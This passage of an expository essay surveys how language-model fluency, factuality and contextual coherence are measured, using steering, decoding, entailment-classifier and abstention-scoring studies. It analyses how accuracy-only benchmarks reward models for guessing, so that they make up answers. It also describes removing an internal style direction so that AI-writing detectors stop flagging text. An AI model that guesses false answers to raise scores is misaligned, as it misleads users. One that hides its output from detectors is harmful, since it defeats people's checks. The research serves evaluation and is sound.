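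The result limits what premise 1 can support. Both copies learned Norwegian in pre-training, but that did not guarantee that they would still write it equally well after later training.

### Interventions that can damage a model's language

Researchers also change what finished models say through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it writes. The steered state is h + αv, where h is the state at one layer, v is a direction associated with a trait such as cheerfulness, and α is the strength. Later layers have only processed states that occur naturally. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that strong steering, or weaker steering that accumulates over many tokens, moves the state out of that range. The text then becomes repetitive and its perplexity rises.

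How much steering damages fluency varies a great deal. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models averaged 49.3 for linguistic coherence, while models given the same aims in a written prompt averaged about 88. In *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, perplexity rose only from 13.98 to 16.05.

Model editing changes a small set of parameters to overwrite a fact, such as who runs a company. The same parameters help predict words in unrelated sentences, so a large edit, or a long series of small ones, can disturb those predictions too. Compression stores each parameter less precisely or removes some parameters. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 4 leaves 16 possible values instead of 65,536, and the rounding errors pass from layer to layer. Heavy compression can change which word is most probable, though mild compression seldom does.

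Reinforcement learning can damage a model's language if it rewards only the final answer. A model might solve a maths problem once in clear English and once in a mixture of English and Chinese with half the words missing. If both attempts reach the right number, they get the same reward, so the reward does not favour readable text. Developers often limit the problem by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured language mixing in two models working in Greek. They switched language 16.4 and 9.7 times per 100 sentences, and fine-tuning reduced both figures to zero. The study does not show that answer-only rewards had caused the switching.

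Restrictive decoding limits which words a model may choose without changing the model itself. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of preventing Llama 3.1 70B from reproducing copyrighted books. Some methods also used TinyComma, a small model trained only on openly licensed text. The table shows the best scores each method reached while closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and TinyComma. Fluency was rated from 1 to 5 by an LLM judge on continuations of novels, and factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

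| Method | How it restricts the choice of words | Fluency | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | Rejects any token that would complete a sequence found in a blocked text | 3.18 | 37% |
| CP-Fuse | Balances closeness to both models | 3.21 | 20% |
| RCAD | Lowers the probability of tokens that a blocked text makes likelier | 3.38 | 37% |
| TokenSwap | Takes the probabilities of common words from the small model | 3.77 | 44% |
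| Anchored Decoding | Limits how far the output may move from the small model | 4.02 | 53% |

MemFree scores low because the model has to use another word when the natural next word is on the blocked list, and the rest of the sentence has to follow from that substitute.

One result of the same experiment fits poorly with premise 2. Without any restriction, TinyComma scored 3.0 for fluency, while a larger openly licensed model, Comma 7B, scored 4.1. TinyComma had trained on about 170 billion tokens, far more than models seem to need to learn common grammar. The judge probably marked TinyComma down for faults such as repetition, which appear over a long passage even when each sentence is grammatical.

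### Fluency as a check that nothing broke

An intervention can stop a model from reproducing a novel or writing offensive text by making it output gibberish. Researchers who intervene in a model therefore report the fluency of its output to show that they did not reach their goal this way.

Some steering studies build a fluency check into their method. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, increased the steering strength step by step until the text was no longer fluent. They measured fluency with a classifier trained on human judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and required a score of at least 0.95 out of 1. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), the score for fluency and format fell as steering grew stronger, and the graph connects points only where that score stayed above 4.0.

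Others use the original, unsteered model as the standard for fluency. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computes the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of the steered model's response under the unsteered model. A higher value means that the unsteered model predicts the text less well. The researchers compare this value with the one for the unsteered model's own response to the same prompt.

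It helps to report fluency separately from the intended effect. Some evaluations of steering take the geometric mean of three scores, for the presence of the intended concept, fluency and instruction following. A method that scores 1, 0.5 and 1 then gets the same combined score, 0.79, as one that scores 0.5, 1 and 1, although the first made the text less fluent and the second only had a weak effect. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) separates success from fluency for this type of comparison.

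A model can pass the check and still be damaged. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering made text less coherent in ways that could not be predicted from declines in fluency or knowledge. Blas and colleagues illustrate fluent steering with an essay that describes a fish as "optimistic, friendly, and optimistic", a repetition that a grammar test will not catch.

In a fluency check, unlike most experiments, the researcher hopes to find no difference. A small study will usually find none even if one exists. Researchers should therefore choose the largest acceptable loss of fluency in advance and test whether the data rule out a larger loss.

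### Raters can tell damaged text from good text

Human raters could not serve as a check if they gave everything a high fluency score. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ContextBench* with text that ranged from normal to badly broken. They were looking for small changes to a prompt that alter a model's behaviour. In one task, a program rewrote one sentence of a short story to make the model predict a different word later in the story. The rewritten sentences included "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear" and "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

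Five annotators rated 80 such sentences, 20 from each of four methods, from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural), and used the whole scale. Their average scores had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, which implies about 0.79 for a single annotator. The averages also had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, so people almost always gave higher ratings to the sentences to which a language model assigned higher probability.

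This makes it less likely that fluency scores cluster elsewhere merely because people cannot judge fluency. However, the faults in these sentences were far more obvious than a wrong article. The wide range of quality also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, which may be why Kann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.325 for perplexity on shortened sentences. Cross-entropy also fails at the low end of its range, where texts often repeat the same word, so Graham and colleagues accepted only texts with values between 3 and 9.

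Native speakers can also agree on the fluency of less extreme text. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026), four native speakers rated 800 Hindi texts, some written by people and some by models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.719 for fluency but only 0.456 for coherence, even though coherence was a yes-or-no question and fluency had three levels.

### AI-like writing style

Later training also gives models a recognisable style, with polished phrasing, hedging and very regular structure. To measure this, Anand and colleagues gave base models and their later-trained versions the same openings from human-written essays, news articles, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

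The first test measured how much of each text appeared word for word in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, human writing overlapped most with the collection, followed by text from base models and then text from post-trained models. The second test used AI-writing detectors. Pangram, the most accurate, flagged 98.5% of the texts from post-trained models but only 9.2% of those from base models. Differences in prompt format explain part of this gap. With identical prompts, the post-trained versions of three models still had detection rates 31 to 90 percentage points higher than the base versions.

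To locate the style inside a model, Anand and colleagues did the following:

1. They recorded the internal states of the base model and the later-trained model as each continued 25 openings.
2. At each layer, they subtracted the base model's average state from the later-trained model's and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction v.
3. They removed each layer's direction in turn while the later-trained model wrote, and kept the one whose removal lowered Pangram's detection rate most.

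Removing a direction v means replacing each state x with x − α(x·v)v, where x·v is the amount of v in x. At α = 1, none of v remains. Removing the direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 points in seven of 11 models, but by less than 10 points in three. In the four models also tested with random directions, removing a random direction never lowered the rate by more than 1.6 points.

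Removing the direction reduced fluency, though not to the level of the base models. An LLM judge compared 50 sets of continuations on a five-point scale. The ordinary later-trained models scored 1.69 points higher than the base models and 0.76 higher than the same models with the direction removed. In a check with 60 pairs, people found smaller gaps of 0.86 and 0.50. Two of the five models compared had hardly changed in style, so the average may not reflect the loss of fluency in models where the method worked. Raising α reduced detection further but did more harm to fluency and relevance, and some of that further reduction probably came from the text getting worse.

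The 1.69-point gap is also evidence that pre-training does not account for all of a chatbot's fluency. Later training may improve grammar little, but it seems to teach models to write continuations that are easier to follow.

### Whether naturalness counts as fluency

The Norwegian researchers call text fluent if it reads as though a native speaker wrote it. There is a good case for this definition, because native speakers notice even grammatical, clear translationese and prefer text without it. If a fluency score didn't count translationese, the two Norwegian models would score the same, which would hide a fault that matters to their users.

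Naturalness depends on the reader. Sinanta and colleagues used a Javanese dictionary that mainly represents the Yogyakarta variety, but their annotator spoke the Arekan dialect and gave lower ratings because some valid words were unfamiliar. Even among the five Norwegians, individual raters agreed with the group's preference only 83% of the time, excluding ties.

AI-like style shows why naturalness shouldn't simply mean resemblance to human writing. The judge preferred the later-trained models for fluency in 94% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Defining fluency by resemblance would instead favor base models, because their text overlaps more with human text and detectors seldom flag it.

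A reasonable compromise is to ask whether a competent speaker of the relevant language variety could have written the sentence. Translationese often fails this test, so it should lower a fluency score. Polished, hedged prose passes because many people write that way. Evaluators who care about it should score it separately as style.

### When to measure fluency

Researchers should measure fluency unless they already have ratings near the top of the scale for the same model, in the same language and with the same settings. Once such ratings exist for an English hotel-booking system like PPTOD or SOLOIST, its developers could reasonably skip the measurement. They would need to measure fluency again if they launched the system in Minangkabau, fine-tuned it on translated dialogues, compressed it heavily or steered it.

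The raters should be native speakers of the users' variety of the language, and they should see only the text. This can take a lot of time (each of the five Norwegian raters spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs), but a short pilot is often enough to decide whether a full study is worthwhile. If a careful reader finds no fault in 50 randomly chosen texts, the true share of flawed texts is probably below 6%, and if the reader finds none in 300, it is probably below 1%.

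## Measuring factuality

The developers of an English booking system may be able to skip fluency ratings, but they still have to decide what to measure instead. Su and colleagues pointed to other qualities, and of these, their two systems differed most in truthfulness. However, researchers use names such as "truthfulness", "factuality" and "hallucination" for at least three different standards, and a reply can meet one of them and fail another.

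### Three standards

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if it agrees with a source the system received, such as a document or database. Evaluators can also check whether it agrees with a reference answer written in advance, as Su and colleagues' graders did with the human clerk's reply.

Suppose the database lists a room at the Acorn on Friday for £60 and parking for £5. The hotel still charges £5 for parking but now charges £65 for the room, and nobody has updated the database. The human clerk misreads the entry and writes, "The Acorn has a room on Friday, and parking is free."

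| Reply | True of the world | Supported by the database | Supported by the clerk's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Acorn has a room on Friday. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The room costs £60. | No | Yes | No |
| The room costs £65. | Yes | No | No |
| Parking is free. | No | No | Yes |

These failures need different fixes. A system that quotes £60 has worked correctly, and someone should correct the database. If the system quotes £65, it did not get the figure from the database and is probably right by luck. A grader who saw only what the clerk wrote would give the reply about parking full marks.

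Su and colleagues' scale also has a gap. It covers only support and contradiction, but the clerk did not mention a price, so the clerk's reply neither supports nor contradicts either of the two prices. Graders have to decide for themselves how to score a reply that only adds information.

Researchers do not name these two kinds of failure consistently. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, cite a common definition in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Kalai and colleagues, whose mathematical argument about rare facts came up earlier, instead call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. A true statement that the source does not mention is an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but not a hallucination under the second.

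Most human evaluations measure faithfulness. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 64 evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summarisation. Only seven papers checked the output against knowledge from outside the source, and for 11 it was unclear what the annotators had checked against. So when a paper reports that one system hallucinates less than another, readers often need to look up which standard it used, and the paper does not always make this clear. Twenty-seven of the papers also reported no measure of agreement between annotators.

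Researchers can also test faithfulness separately from factual accuracy by altering the source. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023), annotators changed well-known facts in Wikipedia passages. To be faithful to an altered passage, a model has to give an answer that is wrong about the world instead of the correct one it may remember. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 65.7 out of 100 for its use of the source with the original passages and 60.3 with the altered ones. Most of the other models also did somewhat worse with the altered passages, which suggests that they were partly relying on what they remembered.

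The appropriate standard depends on the system's purpose. A summary should be faithful to its document even if the document is wrong, but a chatbot's answer to a general question should be true. For a system like PPTOD, a program could compare every name and price in a reply with the database. This would cost less than using graders, and the result would not depend on what one clerk happened to write.

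### Checking claims one at a time

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text loses information. A widely used alternative is to split the text into claims:

1. A language model rewrites each sentence as short statements that each contain one piece of information. In an example from Lee and colleagues, "Napoleon is a French general" becomes "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general".
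2. A search program finds passages that bear on each claim, unless the evaluator has supplied the source.
3. A person or a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. This is called precision.

The best-known early version of this method is FActScore, which Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and others introduced in 2023. The method measures faithfulness when the evidence is a supplied document, and approximates truth about the world when the evidence is an encyclopedia or a web search, as in He and colleagues' biographies.

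A developer who optimised for precision would end up with a system that gives very little information. Suppose a user asks for a description of the Acorn, and the reply makes ten claims. If the evidence supports eight of them, the reply's precision is 80%. A reply consisting only of "The Acorn is a hotel" makes one claim and has a precision of 100%.

To correct this, evaluators can list the facts that a good answer should contain and measure recall, the share of those facts that the answer includes. They usually combine precision P and recall R into the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. In the table, the evaluator has listed ten required facts. The full answer covers seven of them, because one of its eight supported claims is not on the list.

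| Reply | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 8 of 10 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| "The Acorn is a hotel" | 1 of 1 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Full answer plus ten trivial truths | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% | 79% |

F1 scores the one-line answer far below the full one. But it also rises when the system pads its answer with statements such as "The Acorn has a door". A separate score for conciseness would detect the padding.

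Lee and colleagues used F1 in this way. They had GPT-3.5 draft questions about Wikipedia passages and selected 480 of them. They then split the passages into claims and had annotators mark the ones that an answer needed. To illustrate the two kinds of error, they describe a company that asks a model about job candidates' CVs. The model can make a candidate look worse than they are by leaving out a qualification, or better by adding one from its memory. Lee and colleagues found that models did not always use the source well even when they scored high on the older test, which checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the response.

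The checker in step 3 also makes mistakes, and these make systems look more alike than they are. Suppose it accepts 90% of the claims that the evidence supports and 30% of the claims that it doesn't. A system whose claims are 80% correct will then score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, and one whose claims are 90% correct will score 84%. The measured gap is six points, although the real gap is ten. By the formula used earlier for fluency ratings, detecting the smaller gap takes about 670 independent claims per system instead of about 200. A study that finds no difference in factuality may therefore have missed a real one because its checker was poor.

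Lee and colleagues compared five checkers with human judgements. The correlation was 84.1 (out of 100) for a small model trained to match passages to search queries, 78.7 for GPT-4, and 88.6 between one person and another. The small model's result is surprising because a passage can be relevant to a claim and still contradict it. The model may do worse on claims where only a number or a "not" is wrong.

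The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. Suppose the ten claims come in five sentences with two claims each, and a sentence fails if either of its claims is false. If both false claims are in the same sentence, four of five sentences pass and the score is still 80%. If they are in different sentences, only three pass and the score drops to 60%. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both split text the same way.

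Min and colleagues combined the two approaches in their study of summaries. Annotators checked faithfulness sentence by sentence, but checked completeness against a list of key facts, which differed by type of document. For a booking conversation, for example, the list covered what the user requested, the price and the time. To help annotators judge faithfulness, the researchers used one copy of a language model to generate an argument that a sentence was faithful, a second to generate an argument that it was not, and a third to review both arguments and generate a proposed verdict. Three crowd workers then made their own decisions.

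Two specialists judged the resulting labels to be 93% accurate, compared with 80% for an earlier collection they also checked. Even with this help, the annotators agreed less about faithfulness than about whether a summary contained a key fact, with agreement coefficients of 0.58 and 0.79, respectively. Su and colleagues' graders also agreed least on truthfulness. Deciding whether a document supports a sentence is difficult, especially when the sentence condenses several passages.

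### Testing whether the source entails each sentence

Splitting and searching take many calls to a language model. A method that needs less computation uses a small classifier trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another (the second follows from the first), contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier takes the source as the first text and one sentence of the output as the second, and gives a probability for each of the three possibilities.

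In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) applied this method to summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for three audiences (doctors, patients and insurers), for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. For each summary, Williams computed the average probability of entailment and the share of sentences whose probability exceeded 0.5.

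The average entailment probability was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. Williams concludes that the record only weakly supports most of the sentences. The low figures could mean that even current models invent a great deal when they summarise, or that the classifier is bad at recognising support. Williams also cites a study by Asgari and others in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found hallucinations in only 1.47% of them. That study used different documents and models, so the two results do not contradict each other, but an average entailment probability of 0.16 does not mean that 16% of sentences are true to the source.

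A human check gives more reason to doubt the classifier. One annotator scored 51 outputs from 1 to 3 on six qualities, where 3 means fully faithful. The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims, so the annotator found many statements that went beyond the record. But the classifier did not identify the summaries that contained them. The correlation between average entailment and the human score for unsupported claims was −0.058 (95% confidence interval about −0.33 to 0.22), which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The correlation with all six qualities combined was 0.304.

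According to Williams, the test fails because a plausible invention does not contradict the source and so gets a normal entailment score. That would be a fault in the classifier rather than in the idea of an entailment test, because a sentence that the source neither supports nor contradicts should get a high probability for "neither" and a low one for entailment. A small classifier may mistake familiar medical language for support. It may also perform poorly on trial records because of their length and layout, since developers usually train such classifiers on pairs of short texts.

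Another correlation seems to have the wrong sign. Williams reports that the classifier's contradiction score was positively correlated with the human score for selective reporting, and takes this to mean that the classifier can detect one-sided summaries. But a high human score means a summary is balanced. Unless Williams reversed one of the scales, summaries with higher contradiction scores tended to be more balanced. Perhaps balanced summaries contain more negative findings, such as "the drug did not reduce pain", and the classifier misclassified these as contradictions.

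The 0.5 cut-off can also exaggerate small differences between summaries. If every sentence in one summary scores 0.51 and every sentence in another scores 0.49, the first gets 100% and the second gets 0%. A lower cut-off would let more invented claims pass, and a higher one would reject more good paraphrases. The made-up examples below show errors that no cut-off will fix.

| Summary | Trial record | Why the test can go wrong |
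|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered blood sugar and was well tolerated." | Supports only the first half | The sentence gets one score for two claims |
| "The record does not report side effects." | Contains nothing about side effects | The sentence is true and follows the prompt, but nothing in the record states it |
| Does not mention side effects | Lists several serious ones | There is no sentence to score |

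The last row describes a weakness that precision shares. A summary can leave out every inconvenient fact and still pass, so an entailment test needs a separate check for completeness.

Large samples can also make a tiny improvement look important. Williams gave the models ten related research abstracts for each trial and generated all 1,800 summaries again. The share of sentences above the cut-off rose by 0.013, with p below 0.0001. If a summary has about eight sentences, that is one more passing sentence in roughly every ten summaries. The test had enough data to detect a difference that few readers would notice, whereas the fluency test in Su and colleagues' study had too little to detect a small difference. Because the classifier did not track unsupported claims, the improvement may not mean that the models invented less.

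### Short questions and the option to abstain

Questions with one short answer avoid most of these difficulties. The answer to "When was this person born?" needs no splitting, and a grader can compare it with a stored answer. The stored answer is a reference, like the clerk's reply, but its author has tried to make sure that it is the only true answer. The test measures truth about the world as long as the reference is correct and up to date.

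Each response is right, wrong or an abstention, and how evaluators score abstentions changes which system looks best. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring method encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

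Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would be right a quarter of the time if they guessed the other 40. One abstains on all 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten more right and scores 70, but also gives 30 false answers. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy will choose the system that makes up answers.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with some false statements. The researchers conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not help much as long as most influential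 benchmarks reward guessing.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule stated in the question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake. *Why AI keeps making up facts*, a United Nations University article about the research, gives it as 3. The next table applies the rule to the two systems.

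| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious system | Guessing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The systems tie at t = 0.25 because exactly a quarter of the guesses are right. Guessing scores better than abstaining at lower thresholds and worse at higher ones.

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, and earlier tests for hallucination have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, neither of the two systems is better in general, because their ranking depends on a penalty that the evaluator chose but did not disclose. If it is stated, a system can guess when t is below 0.25 and abstain when it is above, which scores at least as well as both systems at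 every threshold. The rule also exposes overconfidence, because a system that assigns its guesses an 80% chance of being right, when the true figure is 25%, will still guess at t = 0.75 and lose heavily.

The argument shows which strategy is best under each scoring rule, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from the way people score them. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but set the wrong incentives. Those incentives affect a model only if its developers train it on such scores or use them to choose between versions.

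The strength of the incentive to guess depends on the questions. Blind guessing adds about ten right answers on 40 questions with four options each, but only about 0.1 on 40 questions about unknown birthdays. The pressure to guess therefore probably comes mainly from multiple-choice tests and from questions on which the model has partial knowledge. But guessing birthdays doesn't lower accuracy either, so measuring accuracy gives developers no reason to stop it. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

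Access to a search engine does not solve the problem, because a model still has to decide what to do when the search finds nothing useful. The rule also does not cover everything people do when unsure, such as giving a less precise answer. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a correct and fairly useful answer to the birthday question, but a grader comparing answers with a stored date would probably mark it wrong.

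### Whether the scores separate systems

Premise 3 holds only if systems that write equally well still differ in factuality. If factuality scores are also about to reach their ceiling, researchers who gave up fluency ratings will soon face the same problem again.

In spring 2026, language models still had plenty of room to improve on tests of world knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and has since replaced, answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score of any model at the time. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was 86%.

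The two figures add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. GPT-5.5 did not get 43% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all the questions, and presumably abstained on the remaining 6%. The table compares GPT-5.5 with an invented model that answers fewer questions correctly but abstains more often.

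| | GPT-5.5 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 20% |
| Wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Abstained | 6% | 40% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 61% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 50% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 20 | −20 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −54 | −100 |

The invented model has a much lower hallucination rate, yet it makes more false statements and is right less often when it answers. So a lower rate does not necessarily mean that a model is more reliable. Live in the Future describes GPT-5.5 as wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it goes beyond its training data, but the rate covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly. When it attempted an answer, it was right about 61% of the time. It hardly ever abstained, which is the more serious finding. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher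 by declining every question, although a model that knew about the penalty might have behaved differently.

The top score of 57% shows that no model was near a perfect score, but not how far apart the leading models were. The pre-training studies described earlier give better evidence of differences between models. For instance, OLMo-2 answered almost twice as many questions about obscure facts as the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia alone.

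Results on faithfulness are less favourable to premise 3. Min and colleagues had each model summarise 150 English documents. The table gives the human annotators' scores for six large models, all from 2024.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 52.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0% | 37.1% | 73.7% |
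| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 39.2% | 81.3% |

The models' faithfulness scores span six percentage points, and their completeness scores span 18. If the faithfulness of one model's summaries has a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The study could then distinguish the first model from the last, but not most models ranked next to each other. Completeness separates the models much better and changes their order. Gemma is third for faithfulness but last for completeness, so a developer who looked only at faithfulness would not notice how much its summaries leave out.

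Faithfulness is already close to its ceiling when the source is short and simple, as it was for the largest models that Kochelka and colleagues tested in English and for the news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated. Su and colleagues looked beyond fluency because it had the same limitation.

A system can score near 100% for factuality and still make serious errors. The clinicians in the study that Williams cites found no hallucination in 98.5% of sentences. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in nine eight-sentence summaries would contain at least one hallucination. The clinicians also classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A hospital would learn more from counting the summaries that contain a major error than from the percentage of faithful sentences, and could more easily see whether one system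 is safer than another.

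## Measuring coherence with the context

A system can write fluently, state only true things and still answer the wrong question or lose track of what the user wants. Coherence with the context, which is whether a text fits what came before it, has at least four parts:

- Relevance: the reply responds to the user's last message.
- Consistency: the reply does not contradict anything earlier in the conversation.
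- Keeping track of changes: when the user changes a request, the reply follows the new version and keeps everything that did not change.
- Order: a long text presents its sentences in an order that readers can follow, and introduces people and things before referring back to them.

Researchers define coherence differently. Galetzka and colleagues base their definition on the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxim "be relevant". If a chatbot assigned the personality of a 40-year-old accountant claims to be a student, they call the reply inconsistent, which they treat as a separate fault from incoherence. Two studies that both report "coherence" may therefore have measured different things.

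### A booking that changes

In the PPTOD dialogue that Su and colleagues print, the user asks whether the Gonville Hotel is in the same price range as the Curry Garden, an expensive restaurant. A mistaken "yes" would still be coherent, but "The Curry Garden serves Indian food" would be incoherent despite being true.

The user then asks for a room for two people for two nights from Sunday, and settles for one night when that booking fails. PPTOD replies that it has booked the room but does not mention the length of the stay. At this point in the original conversation, the human clerk confirms the booking for one night, on Sunday.

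The table lists invented replies to the user's last request and what a judge would have to see to notice the fault in each.

| Reply | Fault | What the judge has to see |
|---|---|---|
| "I've booked one night, so the room is yours for both nights." | Contradicts itself | The reply |
| "The Curry Garden is in the centre of town." | Irrelevant | The user's last message |
| "I've booked two nights from Sunday." | Ignores the change | The user's last message |
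| "I've booked one night from Monday." | Changes a detail that the user did not change | The user's previous message |
| "I've booked a guest house for Sunday night instead." | The user ruled out guest houses | A message from three turns earlier |
| "I've booked your room", when the system has recorded two nights | Books the wrong stay | The system's record |

A judge who sees only the reply can detect only the first fault, while one who reads the whole conversation can detect all but the last. PPTOD's own reply was worded much like the reply with the last fault, although its record correctly showed one night. Evaluators of a booking system therefore need to check the record as well as the text.

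In a separate test, Su and colleagues counted how often the system's whole record matched the one that human annotators had made. PPTOD's matched 53.4% of the time and SOLOIST's 53.2%. The two systems were about equally good at tracking requests, so PPTOD's lead in the coherency ratings probably came from something else, such as relevance. Exact matching also counts correct records as errors when the annotators make mistakes. In the printed dialogue, for example, PPTOD's record correctly includes the name of the hotel, which the annotators left out.

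### Single sentences and whole documents

A 2018 dispute about machine translation showed how much ratings depend on the amount of text that raters see. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a system had reached human parity, defined as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for its translations and human ones. This definition has the same weakness as the fluency comparison between PPTOD and the human clerk. In addition, the raters judged one sentence at a time.

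In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired eight professional translators to compare the same machine and human translations again. Four saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that expressed its meaning better (adequacy), while the other four saw only the two translations and chose the better English (fluency). The translators judged both isolated sentences and whole news articles averaging about eight sentences.

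| Question | Text shown | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy | Article | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency | Article | 50% | 22% | 29% |

For adequacy, the raters had no significant preference when they saw single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. Läubli and colleagues found a likely reason in an article about a new app. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep the name consistent, and raters couldn't notice the inconsistency from a single sentence.

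The statistical evidence for the reversal is weaker than its fame suggests. Four people judged the same 50 articles, so their 200 ratings are not independent. The correction used for Su and colleagues' graders raises the p-value for adequacy from about 0.03 to about 0.06. The fluency result is much stronger, and raters preferred the human translation on fluency even when judging single sentences. Language models can now translate a whole article at once and avoid this error, but a rater who sees one sentence at a time still cannot check whether they did.

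### How much of a conversation raters need

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how context affects ratings of dialogue. Crowd workers judged replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. In one task they judged whether a recommendation was relevant to the request, and in a separate task they judged how useful the reply was. Some workers saw none of the earlier messages, some saw a few, and some saw all of them.

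| Earlier messages shown | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant. Siro and colleagues think these workers gave the system the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. Showing raters too little context can therefore make a system look more coherent than it is. When workers rated usefulness, they agreed with each other less if they saw the full conversation. Workers in this task also saw the user's next message, and the full conversation sometimes made that message harder to interpret.

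Reading whole conversations is slow, so the researchers also tried showing raters only the user's first request. The ratings were similar to those given with the full conversation, but users in these conversations rarely changed their minds. In the hotel dialogue, a rater who saw only the first request, for two nights, would mark the correct booking as a mistake.

### Marking errors in long texts

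An overall score, like the consistency scores in *TinyStories* or the passage ratings that separated Tan and colleagues' news writers, does not show where a long text went wrong. For *SNaC* (2022), a study of book and film summaries, annotators therefore read each summary in segments of two to four sentences. They compared each segment with everything before it, marked the words that caused a problem and chose a type of error. They checked whether the summary made sense as a text, not whether it was faithful to its source.

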